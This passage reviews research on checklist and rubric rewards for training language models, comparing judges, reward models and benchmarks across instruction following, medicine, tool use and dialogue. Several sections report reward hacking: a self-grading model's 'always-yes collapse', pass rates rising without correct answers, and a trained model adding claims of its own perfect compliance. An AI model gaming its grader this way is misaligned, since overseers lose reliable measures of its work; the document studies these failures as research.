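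Finetuning the student on answers written by GPT-OSS-120B worked less well than training it with either kind of verdict. Finetuning raised IFEval to 81.93 but lowered MATH500 to 83.6, and reinforcement learning with the 20B judge scored higher on both tests.

### Item verdicts without partial credit

A checklist can also be used without partial credit, rewarding only answers that pass every item, as IFDecorator does. If the 20B judge's errors were independent across items, a complete answer to a five-item prompt would pass all five checks 51% of the time, and an answer missing one item would pass 16% of the time. The judge's overall verdict passes 48% of complete answers and 34% of incomplete ones. Separate checks would therefore give a more accurate verdict even without partial credit.

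He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, compared the two rewards on Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model from Meta, using a judge they had finetuned on human verdicts. Their benchmark of difficult instructions, also called AdvancedIF, counts an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion. The model scored 51.4 before this training, 58.1 after training with an all-or-nothing reward, and 53.6 after training with a reward for the fraction of criteria met.

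The paper reports an overall score of 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two rewards, which puts it between them. But 55.7 is also the mixture's score on one of the three categories, and its three category scores average 52.8, which would put it last. The fractional reward's category scores are also odd. It scored 64.4 on instructions carried over from earlier turns, eight points above the all-or-nothing reward, but was far behind on complex single-turn requests. Either partial credit suits carried-over instructions much better, or two columns in the results were swapped.

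He and colleagues suggest that the strict reward won because it matches the benchmark's own scoring and because errors on individual criteria add noise to the fraction. The starting model also matters. Maverick already completed about half of these prompts, so most groups of answers would have contained some successes to learn from.

### The checklist and the judge

Soft-RLVR can fail because the checklist asks for the wrong things or because the judge gives the wrong verdicts. To separate the two, Dash and colleagues varied them independently and compared IFEval scores after 200 steps:

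| Who wrote the checklist | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B (the student before training) | 75.07 | 80.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41 | 84.00 |
| Nobody: the true constraints served as items | 85.90 | 86.58 |

Training on exact rules reached 87.20 at the same point. With the true constraints as the checklist, the judges' mistakes therefore lowered the score by only 1.3 points for the 20B judge and 0.6 for the 120B judge. Using DeepSeek-R1's checklists instead lowered it by another 3.5 and 2.6 points, respectively. In this setting, better checklists would have helped more than a better judge.

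The stronger judge helped most when the checklists were poor, adding 5.9 points with Command R7B's lists but only 0.7 with the true constraints. The judge receives the full instruction with each item, so a capable one can perhaps infer what a vague item was meant to check, but it can't make up for a missing item.

The paper's examples of bad items are for a request that asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". "Is the response engaging?" adds a requirement the user never made. "Does the response mention Paris and use three bullet points?" combines two requirements, so an answer that meets only one gets no credit for it.

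Even with a good checklist, splitting a judgment into small questions helps only if the judge can answer them. When a frozen copy of the untrained Command R7B judged answers against DeepSeek-R1's checklists, the student finished at 73.83, almost exactly its starting score.

### When the model grades itself

In Soft-SVeRL, the student judges its own answers with its current weights, which change at every step. Training therefore doesn't require running a second model, which would suit a developer who has no stronger judge. In the simplest version, the student's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 over 400 steps.

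Dash and colleagues call the failure always-yes collapse. A model that both writes and grades can increase its reward by writing better answers or by passing more of the answers it already writes, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two. If the grader accepts the book list even though the authors are missing, the reward rises from 0.8 to 1.0 without any improvement in the text. The grader is also likely to share the writer's blind spots, so it will be most lenient on the writer's most common mistakes.

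A grader that said yes to everything would give all eight answers in a group the same reward. The student would then learn nothing from GRPO, but that alone would not lower its score by 19 points. The damage probably happens earlier, when the grader is lenient about some kinds of bad answer but still strict about others, so that bad answers get the highest rewards in their groups. The frozen copy of the student did no such harm as a grader in its 200-step run, which suggests that the damage comes from letting the grader change, not just from using a weak one.

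The full version of Soft-SVeRL has several safeguards. The student grades each item three or eight times, and the item passes only if at least 75% of the votes are yes. It also practises grading on examples with known labels, and on a "replay" set of its own recent answers. An item enters the replay set as met if at least 75% of the votes were yes, and as unmet if no more than 37.5% were. The last safeguard is a penalty on yes votes for answers that failed at least one item. Together they give the objective

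J = J_gen + λ_v J_ver − λ_p J_part

where J_gen is the reward for writing, J_ver the reward for grading labelled items correctly and J_part the rate of yes votes on failed answers. The two λ values set how much grading practice and the penalty count. Soft-SVeRL also scales down the reward for incomplete answers.

With labelled examples, three votes and a penalty weight of 0.5, the student reached 74.77 on IFEval after 100 steps. Lowering the weight to 0.1 raised the score to 75.56. The heavier penalty may have worked less well because the published selection rule also penalises yes votes on items that an otherwise failing answer does meet. Adding replay brought the score to 76.27, and using eight votes brought it to 77.02.

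The best result is 3.1 points above the untrained student, a modest gain for such a complex method. It isn't directly comparable with the 84.20 from the 20B judge, because that run lasted five times as long. More seriously, the collapse appeared over 400 steps but the protected runs stopped at 100, so nobody knows whether the safeguards would hold for a full training run. All four protected runs also used labelled examples, so they didn't rely entirely on the student judging itself.

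Other experiments suggest that collapse is common but not inevitable. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote and graded its own solutions to school mathematics problems. In three of five runs, its pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Gupta and Joshi find in their survey that self-generated rewards tend to collapse over long training on large datasets, and that a small amount of outside checking prevents most of the damage. A student can also learn to exploit the errors of a fixed judge.

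The clearest counterexample is *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025). In this study, Qwen3-32B trained on 4,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with grading criteria written by physicians, and graded its own answers using its current weights. On the benchmark's hardest questions, with GPT-4.1 as the final grader, it scored 0.486 to 0.500, compared with 0.446 when a frozen copy graded its answers during training. Its agreement with physicians' verdicts did not decline.

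Several differences from Soft-SVeRL could explain this. The model was much larger, and experts had written the criteria. The scoring may also matter. A yes always raises the score on Soft-SVeRL's checklists, but some HealthBench criteria describe faults and carry negative points, so a grader that answered yes to every item would also apply every penalty.

Another approach is to freeze the grader and give it an easier task. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short fiction, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge compared two stories at a time on one criterion, and a story's reward for that criterion was the share of the other stories in its group that it beat. Because every comparison has a loser, the rewards can't rise for all the stories in a group at once.

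Training began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, and the newest always counted for half the reward. The model was still improving after 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred its stories to those of the original model 70.5% of the time. A baseline that scored each story against a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred steps. Yes-or-no verdicts on single answers from the frozen copy of Command R7B had not improved the model trained on them. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a model may be able to pick the better of two answers well before it can reliably judge whether either is good enough.

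## Checklist rewards in medicine, science, long conversations and tool use

Most of the requests in the experiments so far include the requirements for a good response. Anyone can check the hotel reviews against the instruction without knowing anything about hotels. But a question about how much bicarbonate to give a patient contains almost nothing about what makes an answer good or dangerous. In a long conversation, a requirement may come from a message ten turns back, and when a model uses tools, the grader has to assess actions as well as text. Researchers have tried item-level rewards in all of these settings, though with a narrower set of baselines than Viswanathan and colleagues used.

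### Medicine and science

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using about 20,000 medical questions in some runs and about 20,000 science questions in others. For each question, o3-mini or GPT-4o read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items. Each item has a label: essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake). As the judge, GPT-4o-mini turned the rubric into a reward in one of two ways.

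Explicit aggregation takes a weighted average, as RLCF does, but each item gets a yes or no instead of a score. The weights are 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.8 for a pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1.

Explicit aggregation and a single overall rating can score the same answer differently. One medical question concerns a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents of bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. Under explicit aggregation, an answer that does the calculation correctly but recommends all 780 would probably get credit for the formula (1.0), the arithmetic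 (0.7) and the use of the patient's data (0.7), which is 2.4 out of a possible 5.2, or 46%. A judge giving one rating could decide that the dose ruins the answer and give it 1 out of 10.

Gunjal and colleagues compared both methods with a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, a judge that rated them against the reference answer, and a weighted sum over four fixed criteria, such as accuracy and concision. They tested the medical models on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions. The first version of the paper gives these scores, here as percentages:

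| Training signal | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B) | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| Rating without a rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Rating against the reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Four fixed criteria, explicit | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| o3-mini's rubrics, explicit | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o's rubrics, explicit | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| o3-mini's rubrics, implicit | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o's rubrics, implicit | 31.9 | 36.6 |

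Implicit aggregation beat explicit aggregation with both sets of rubrics on both benchmarks. Its best HealthBench score was 28% higher, in relative terms, than that of the judge without a rubric. In the later conference version, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) report gains over rating judges of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond.

The GPQA-Diamond differences are uncertain. Each model was tested four times, and the standard deviation for one of them was 5 points. The best score is also less than 3 points above that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The HealthBench result is more interesting. Training with the single rating produced the better model, even though HealthBench itself adds up points for separate criteria, which ought to favour explicit aggregation.

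None of these baselines used a learned reward model, so the experiment doesn't bear on whether rubrics beat one.

### Knowing the criteria and adding them up

The RLCF experiments did not give the single-score judge the checklist. That judge could have done badly because it had to assess everything at once, or because it lacked the checklist's criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* gives its explicit and implicit judges the same rubric, which makes it easier to tell these explanations apart.

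Most of the gain seems to come from the information in the rubric. Giving the rubric to a judge that still produced one overall rating raised the HealthBench score by 6 to 7 points. Splitting the judgment into four generic criteria, which added no information about the question, made almost no difference (24.7 against 24.9).

Much of the useful information came from the reference answers. A judge that compared each answer with the reference did almost as well as the best rubric. Gunjal and colleagues also trained students on HealthBench's own prompts. Students scored 35.9% when o3-mini wrote the rubrics with a reference answer and 32.4% when it wrote them without one. The choice of rubric writer mattered about as much. When six models, from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen to GPT-4o, wrote rubrics without references, the resulting students scored between 31.1% and 34.2%.

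Tests that removed parts of the rubric support the same conclusion. With implicit aggregation, generic criteria scored 29.0%, the essential items alone 35.6% and the full rubric 37.2%. Leaving out the weights (37.6%) or the pitfalls (38.4%) did not lower the score. The gains came from a broad list of criteria written for the particular question, and the judge apparently did not need explicit weights.

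Explicit aggregation may have lost for reasons that don't count against separate verdicts, such as the wording of the pitfalls. A footnote in the paper describes pitfalls as positive statements, such as "The response avoids misinformation", so meeting one adds to the score. But the prompt for writing medical rubrics requires every pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric is that the answer does not mention the risks of overcorrection. This is literally true of the dangerous answer, and if a yes counts for 0.8, that answer's score rises from 46% to 62%. About 13% of the items in the medical set are pitfalls. Unless the researchers reworded them before training, the weighted sum sometimes rewarded the mistakes it was supposed to penalise. A judge that reads the whole rubric would probably interpret the pitfalls as intended.

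Wrong verdicts are another possible reason. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) recommend a separate model call for each rubric item in *Autorubric*, an open-source tool for grading with rubrics. When they tested this approach on students' answers to college chemistry questions, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of 819 item verdicts, and on 80.7% when the prompt included five graded examples. If GPT-4o-mini made errors at a similar rate, a typical rubric of seven or eight items would contain one or two wrong verdicts.

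The fixed weights may also be at fault. As *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) points out, they express how much an item ought to count, which is different from how well its verdict separates the answers that the model is currently writing. The paper's alternative comes from educational testing, where the standard two-parameter model gives the chance of passing an item as

P(item met) = σ(a(θ − b))

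Here θ is the quality of the answer, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates good answers from bad ones. A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the wording of the item. The method then estimates θ from all the verdicts together and uses that estimate as the reward. With Qwen3.5-4B as the student, it scored an average of 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO across four test sets, including the science set from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Combining item verdicts in a better way can therefore recover some of the lost performance.

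Motwani and colleagues, who trained a story-writing model on one criterion at a time, argue informally against overall verdicts. In their analysis, when a judge compares two answers on K equally important criteria at once, a difference on one criterion shifts the comparison by only 1/K of its size. The signal about that criterion shrinks roughly as 1/K², or to 1/64 with eight criteria. The verdict also gives the model being trained no information about which criterion decided it. But a weighted sum also reduces each item to its share of the total, so the analysis supports training on one criterion at a time more than it supports explicit aggregation.

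Rubrics could still help a developer who can only afford a weak judge. Gunjal and colleagues trained student models with four judges, each with and without rubrics, using implicit aggregation. The rubric raised the student's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini. They conclude that small judges benefit most, but the gain didn't shrink steadily as judges got larger. It was only 0.1 points with the 14-billion-parameter judge and 0.8 with the 32-billion-parameter one. Scale Labs also found a risk with weak judges, which can produce large reward gains on medical and science rubrics that stronger judges don't confirm.

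The gains in medicine may also have more to do with how a model talks to patients than with how well it reasons. In *ClinAlign* (2026), training on medical rubrics that doctors helped supervise raised scores on HealthBench and even on the second version of Arena-Hard, but scores on a test of medical reasoning changed little. This might explain why *Rubrics as Rewards* has a clear result on HealthBench but a weak one on GPQA-Diamond, where only the final answer choice counts.

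### Long conversations and system prompts

He and colleagues at Meta built AdvancedIF, a benchmark of 1,645 prompts. In 736 of them, the model must carry over context or instructions from earlier in a conversation. In another 507, it must obey a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. The other 402 are single requests with at least six instructions each. The system-prompt conversations are the longest, averaging 11 turns and almost 10 criteria.

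Human experts wrote all the prompts and rubrics, and they kept only prompts on which a model's final answer had failed. One rubric, for a conversation about hiking in the Ozarks, includes an item on whether the new answer has replaced two trails from the previous turn. Because the expert named both trails in the item, the judge doesn't have to work out what the user was referring to.

He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick for this kind of task with a method called RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning). Human writers supplied the training prompts, and another copy of Maverick, finetuned on thousands of expert rubrics, wrote the rubrics. The researchers scored this copy's output with F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the experts' criteria and adds few of its own. Finetuning raised F1 from 0.639 to 0.790 on rubrics the model had not seen.

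Another copy was trained as the item judge in two stages. It first learned to imitate human verdicts and the written reasons for them on about 5,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning followed on about 14,000 prompts, with a reward equal to the share of its item verdicts that matched an expert's. Its F1 score against human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini (0.723). The judge receives the whole rubric in one prompt and returns a verdict on each item, which takes less compute than a separate call for each item but makes the halo effect more likely.

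RIFL's final reward is all-or-nothing, the version that did best in He and colleagues' comparison of rewards. The trained model improved in every category:

| Benchmark | Before | After RIFL |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, complex single requests | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvancedIF, earlier turns | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 42.4 | 51.5 |
| AdvancedIF, average | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4 | 40.3 |
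| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 |

The model improved most on system prompts, where it had been weakest, meeting every criterion in about 46 more conversations. On MultiChallenge, a multi-turn benchmark from another group, it gained about eight prompts out of 273. IFEval left little room for improvement. The judge on AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge was o3-mini, whose F1 score shows that it too disagrees with people fairly often.

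The choice of item judge seems to have mattered, although the only evidence is examples. When asked for a child's birthday invitation with just five exclamation marks, the model trained with the unadapted Maverick as its judge wrote the invitation, added a count of its exclamation marks, and then rewrote the whole thing repeatedly. In early experiments the model also learned to add remarks about how perfectly it had followed the instructions. The researchers responded by adding two items to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against answers that break off mid-sentence. RLCF's universal item is the same kind of fix.

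RIFL's only baseline is the same model before training, so the results don't show how checklists compare with a learned reward model or a judge giving one overall grade. RIFL's need for human labels does weaken one practical argument for checklists. He et al. object that a reward model needs a vast amount of preference data, but their own item judge needed human verdicts on some 19,000 prompts, while InstructGPT's reward model needed human rankings on about 33,000.

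### Tool use

A model that uses tools may take several steps to answer a user's message, such as calling a tool, reading the result and calling another. Its reply ends the turn. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on conversations with several such turns.

The researchers started with 310,000 synthetic dialogues from NVIDIA. They used simple rules and then GPT-5 to cut these to 30,000, mostly by removing dialogues with faulty reasoning or unrealistic tool calls. They used 8,000 for ordinary finetuning and another 8,000, all complex, for reinforcement learning. GPT-5 then wrote the checklists from the finished dialogues, listing what the assistant had needed to do in each turn. This cost about $0.10 per dialogue, or roughly $800 in total, a small sum for a project that then ran 64 GPUs for 680 hours.

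RLCF drew its checklists from answers of mixed quality, many of them bad, while CM2 used dialogues that had passed a strict filter. CM2's checklists may therefore leave out mistakes that the original assistant never made. They could also train the student to copy the original assistant's procedures. To prevent this, CM2 prompted GPT-5 to accept any procedure that led to the same verifiable result.

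Each checklist item has a yes/no question, a condition for passing, examples of failure, a weight and a list of other items that must be met first. In one dialogue, the payment on a van was above the user's $500 target. One item, with a weight of 0.2 for that turn, passes only if the assistant suggests something cheaper and doesn't write a promotional caption.

The roughly 5,000 tools in the dialogues are simulated. When the student exactly repeats a call from the original dialogue, the simulator returns the recorded result. Otherwise, a language model generates a plausible one. The same model, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, also judges whether the student satisfies each checklist item. The user's messages are fixed in advance, so the dialogue stops if the student fails an item that the next message depends on.

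An item pays out once, at the step where it is first met, provided that its prerequisites were already in place. The reward for a whole dialogue of L turns is

R = (1/L) Σₜ Σ_c w_{t,c} r_{t,c}

where r_{t,c} is 1 if the student earned item c in turn t, and the weights in each turn add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using these payouts in GRPO. They compared whole dialogues with each other, compared each turn with the same turn in other attempts, or gave every step its own advantage. In the last version, earlier steps shared the credit for an item that a later step completed.

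Step-level rewards initially produced the fastest improvement, followed by turn-level rewards. Both then collapsed, the step-level version sooner and more severely, while training with dialogue-level rewards kept improving. The researchers attribute this to noise in the judge and the simulated tools, which finer rewards let into training more often. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation to keep the updates stable. Comparing 48 attempts instead of 24 helped too, probably because few attempts reach the later turns.

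The final model used dialogue-level rewards. The researchers tested it on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, on two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), and on ToolSandbox:

| Model | τ²-Bench | BFCL, multi-turn | BFCL, web search | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first finetuning | 18.6 | 19.4 | 14.0 | 56.2 |
| More finetuning, on the second 8,000 dialogues | 18.4 | 26.8 | 13.5 | 55.3 |
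| CM2, on the same dialogues | 26.8 | 36.5 | 27.5 | 68.2 |
| The judge model | 32.0 | 34.3 | 20.5 | 65.2 |
| An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model | 32.0 | 37.0 | 15.0 | 65.5 |

Imitating the second set of dialogues helped on only one of the four tests. Training on the same dialogues with checklist rewards helped on all four, with scores 8 to 14 points above the imitating model's, and the student outscored its own judge on three. Judging whether a particular thing happened is evidently easier than making it happen. The web search gain was large only when the search results included snippets of text. The score rose from 18 to 41 with snippets, but only from 9 to 14 without them.

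CM2 compared least well with the other models on τ²-Bench, where conversations can last 200 turns, while its training conversations stopped at 30. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the reasoning model in the table on 5,000 dialogues made to resemble that benchmark. The model scored 32.8 after imitation training and 41.4 after training with checklist rewards. The gain over imitation was largest on telecom tasks (37.0 against 23.7), although no training dialogue covered the telecom tools.

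These gains are substantial, but it isn't clear how much of them comes from the checklists. Unlike its finetuning baseline, CM2 learns both from its own attempts and from verdicts on checklist items. In the IFEval experiments of Dash and colleagues, online training on plain overall verdicts from a large judge also beat finetuning on that judge's answers. Zhang and colleagues describe their approach as sparse in assignment and dense in criteria, meaning few rewards but detailed checklists. They tested only the sparse assignment, since every reinforcement learning run used a checklist. None of the runs used a learned reward model, so CM2 doesn't show how checklists compare with one. The obvious missing experiment would keep the simulator and dialogues but have the judge give one overall verdict on each finished dialogue instead of checking items.

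## Newer reward models, and reward models that read a checklist

The reward models that Viswanathan and colleagues compared with RLCF dated from 2024, and scalar reward models have improved a good deal since. Researchers have also built reward models that write a rubric and then use it to choose between two answers, so the checklist and reward model approaches now overlap.

### Scalar reward models after 2024

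The "Precise IF" part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a grader can detect when an answer breaks an exact constraint. It has 160 prompts, each an ordinary user request with an added constraint, such as answering without the letter u. Each prompt comes with four answers, and programs confirm that one meets the constraint and three break it. The researchers also checked by hand that meeting the constraint had not made the answer worse in other ways. A scalar reward model succeeds if it gives the highest score to the answer that meets the constraint, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

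The two versions of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model from 2024 scored 40.3% and 37.5%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from 2025, is less than a third of the size and scored 66.3%, getting 106 prompts right compared with 60 for the later 2024 version. It also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro (61.9%) and Claude Opus 4 (41.9%), which the researchers prompted to act as judges. RLCF's clearest advantage over Skywork was in following constraints, which is where Skywork has since improved most.

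The 8-billion-parameter V2 model built on Qwen3 scored 93.7 on the original RewardBench, slightly below the old 27-billion-parameter model's 94.3. But it averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, compared with the old model's 71.2. The smallest V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9.

The improvement in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) came from the data. The new models still learn from pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, but the researchers trained them on 26 million pairs, chosen from a pool of 40 million. They started from an earlier Skywork collection of 80,000 pairs. For each pair, a language model described the qualities a user would want and wrote a guideline for judging that request. Human annotators corrected these descriptions and labelled the pairs, using search engines to check facts. The researchers then trained a reward model, found the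 pairs it got wrong, retrieved similar ones and had language models label those, with human-labelled examples as a guide. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. A second stage filtered tens of millions more without further human work.

So the new model's score partly reflects criteria written for individual requests. Although the model doesn't use a checklist when it grades, something like a checklist helped determine its training labels.

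A better reward model does not always train a better student, as Razin and colleagues showed in theory. Malik and colleagues tested this in practice. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 sampled answers, the quality of their picks correlated strongly (0.87) with their RewardBench 2 scores. But when the students were trained with proximal policy optimization, reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good students. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different starting model than the student or had learned from different prompts. The rise from 37.5% to 66.3% therefore weakens the case that RLCF beats scalar reward models in general, but it does not show that the new Skywork model would have won.

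*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) comes closest to repeating the comparison between RLCF and reward models. It trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main RLCF student, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ArmoRM, RLCF and several rubric-based reward models. Its results can be used to check whether RLCF keeps its lead in constraint following, although a Llama-based reward model may be at a disadvantage with a Qwen student.

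*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) tests a model that writes rubrics using the candidate answers. A Qwen3-8B student trained with these rubrics beat one trained with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model by 4.1 to 16.5 points on all four benchmarks. It also beat a student trained with rubrics that a much larger model had written from the prompt alone. But the Skywork model must be one of the 2024 versions, because the V2 series stops at 8 billion parameters.

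### Rubric-RM: learning rubrics from preferences

In *OpenRubrics*, first released in October 2025, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model called Rubric-RM. It consists of a rubric writer and a judge, both trained on preference data.

The pairs come from six public datasets. In one of them, programs select the better answer by checking constraints. The science and medical datasets had no preference labels, so two scalar reward models, one of them the new Skywork model, ranked several answers to each question. Rubric-RM therefore learned partly from the rankings of scalar reward models, the kind of model it is meant to replace.

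GPT-4.1-mini then reads each request with its answers in order of preference and writes a rubric with two kinds of item. "Hard rules" restate the request's explicit requirements, such as a limit on paragraphs. To write "principles", the model notes why the better answer is better, then rewrites each reason as a general quality, such as using sensory language or avoiding unnecessary elaboration. The prompt forbids any item that mentions a particular name, fact or topic.

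That rule makes the principles easier to learn but less informative. A rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* could specify how fast to correct a patient's acidosis, while Rubric-RM's principles can require accuracy but leave the judge to determine the right dose.

A filter removes rubrics that lead to the wrong verdict. A language model compares the answers again with the rubric in front of it, and the researchers compute

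accuracy = (pairs where the verdict matches the label) / (all pairs for the request)

They discard the rubric if its accuracy is below 0.5, and they also discard any single pair with a wrong verdict. This test is weak because most requests with a plain chosen-or-rejected label have only one pair, so a judge that ignored the rubric and guessed would still pass half of them. A rubric can also pass without helping, if the judge would have picked the right answer anyway.

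The researchers finetuned one copy of Qwen3-8B to write rubrics from the request alone and another to judge. The judge first picks a "gatekeeper", the most important item that it can check objectively. It then checks both answers against every item and picks the better one. Unlike RLCF, it doesn't weight the items or compute a total score.

Finetuning made a large difference. On ten tests of picking the better answer, Rubric-RM averaged 70.1, while an unmodified Qwen3-8B following the same two steps averaged 57.7. The best of the other 7-billion-parameter judges in the comparison averaged 61.7. All of those judges write out text before choosing, and the comparison includes no scalar reward models.

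Rubric-RM still makes mistakes that a short program would not. In one example, the answer must have exactly two paragraphs about Nextcloud, a file storage system, and include the keyword "open-source". The better of the two answers meets both conditions. Rubric-RM wrote a sensible rubric, but then wrongly described this answer as having three paragraphs and chose the one without the keyword.

### Rubric-ARM: training the two parts in turn

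Rubric-RM's writer is trained to imitate GPT-4.1-mini's rubrics, without feedback on whether the rubrics it writes help the judge. Rubric-ARM, which Xu and colleagues published in February 2026, adds that feedback. After a similar round of imitation, the researchers freeze the writer and train the judge with GRPO, giving it a reward for choosing the answer that the preference label favours and a further reward for addressing every rubric item in the required format. Then they freeze the judge and train the writer, which receives a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the right answer and 0 otherwise. They repeat this cycle three times.

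RLCF's checklist is meant to cover everything an acceptable answer needs, but Rubric-ARM's reward doesn't measure whether a rubric is complete. Its rubric writer scores equally well with a rubric that omits half the requirements, as long as the remaining items usually pick out the better answer.

The order of training matters because a bad judge gives the writer misleading feedback. If p is the chance that the judge is right with a given rubric, and u is the gradient of that rubric's log-probability, the variance of the writer's update is

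E[p(1 − p)‖u‖²] + Var(p · u)

The first term is the noise from the judge. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a judge that guesses and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. The second term comes from differences between rubrics. It disappears from the judge's updates because the researchers keep the rubric for each pair fixed while the judge trains. The proof that the writer's updates are noisier assumes that the writer's gradients are not too small compared with the judge's, so the experiment is better evidence. When the researchers trained the writer first, average accuracy on the ten tests fell from 74.8 to 72.4, and accuracy on Precise IF from 41.9 to 24.4.

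Judges that compare two answers can also favour one because of its position. On a constraint-following test, an older judge, RRM-7B, was right on 75.8% of pairs with the answers in one order and 29.6% with the order reversed. Rubric-ARM trains with the answers in random order, and reversing them changed its accuracy by only 1.3 points on average.

### Students trained on these rewards

Liu et al. and Xu et al. used their reward models to label pairs for DPO, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. The chat average in this table is the mean of the plain and adjusted win rates on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. "Repeated" marks students trained with several rounds of DPO.

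| Training signal | IFEval, average | InFoBench | IFBench | Chat average | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 77.3 | 78.1 (retest 76.0) | 28.2 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| Skywork, 2024 | 76.4 | 82.0 | – | 47.9 | – |
| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 (retest 81.5) | 28.2 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 | 30.3 | 48.6 | 53.6 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | – | 51.7 | 53.7 |
| RLCF, repeated | 79.5 | 81.8 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 49.7 |
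| Rubric-RM, repeated | 79.4 | 83.3 | 33.7 | 51.3 | 54.0 |
| Rubric-ARM, repeated | 80.8 | 85.0 | 35.4 | 53.4 | 55.7 |

In the original RLCF experiments, training with checklists produced the model that followed constraints better, while training with Skywork produced the better chat model. Training with Rubric-RM comes close to combining these strengths. The resulting model's chat average is 4.5 points above RLCF's and 0.7 above Skywork's, although the model trained with Skywork scores 2.2 points higher on plain Arena-Hard and marginally higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The model trained with Rubric-ARM beats the one trained with Skywork on all four chat measures.

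Rubric-RM has only a small advantage over RLCF on constraint following. It leads by 0.9 points on IFEval, and on InFoBench it is 1.1 points behind or 1.5 ahead, depending on which RLCF score is used. With repeated training, where Xu and colleagues ran both methods themselves, the two are level on IFEval, but Rubric-RM leads by 5.3 points on chat. Learning from preferences seems to have made up for what RLCF lacked on chat but done little for constraint following. Neither paper tests its student models on FollowBench, where RLCF had its clearest win.

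These comparisons change much more than the rubric. RLCF's judge was a prompted 72-billion-parameter model that wasn't trained on preference pairs. Rubric-RM's judge is an 8-billion-parameter model from a newer generation, finetuned on preference data that include Skywork's own collection. The same kind of data made Skywork's reward model good at chat, so Rubric-RM's chat gain may come more from the preference pairs than from the rubrics. Neither paper reports results for a scalar reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on the same pairs, which would separate the two explanations.

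The student's training also differed. RLCF made two passes over the data in batches of 1,024 pairs, while Rubric-RM made one pass in batches of 64 and added a term that trains the student to imitate the chosen answers. Rubric-ARM used almost three times Rubric-RM's learning rate and doubled the weight on imitation, so even in single-round training, its gain over Rubric-RM does not come purely from better grading. The Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM papers both copied the Skywork scores and most of the single-round RLCF scores from Viswanathan and colleagues.

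The medical experiments did not include a comparison with a learned reward model, but the Rubric-RM experiments do. On HealthBench, the untrained student scored 21.6. Training on preferences from ArmoRM, which was not specialised in the subject, raised this to 22.5. Training on preferences from a version of Rubric-RM adapted to science and medicine raised it slightly further, to 23.8.

Xu and colleagues ran an online comparison as well. GRPO needs a number for each answer, and Rubric-ARM only picks a winner. They therefore had the student write one reference answer, always choosing its most likely next token, and compared each sampled answer with it twice, once in each order. An answer earns half a point for each win, so its reward is 0, ½ or 1. The rival was RM-R1, a judge trained to reason before it chooses:

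| Training signal | IFEval, average | IFBench | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 28.2 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with RM-R1 | 78.4 | 30.6 | 53.2 | 42.7 |
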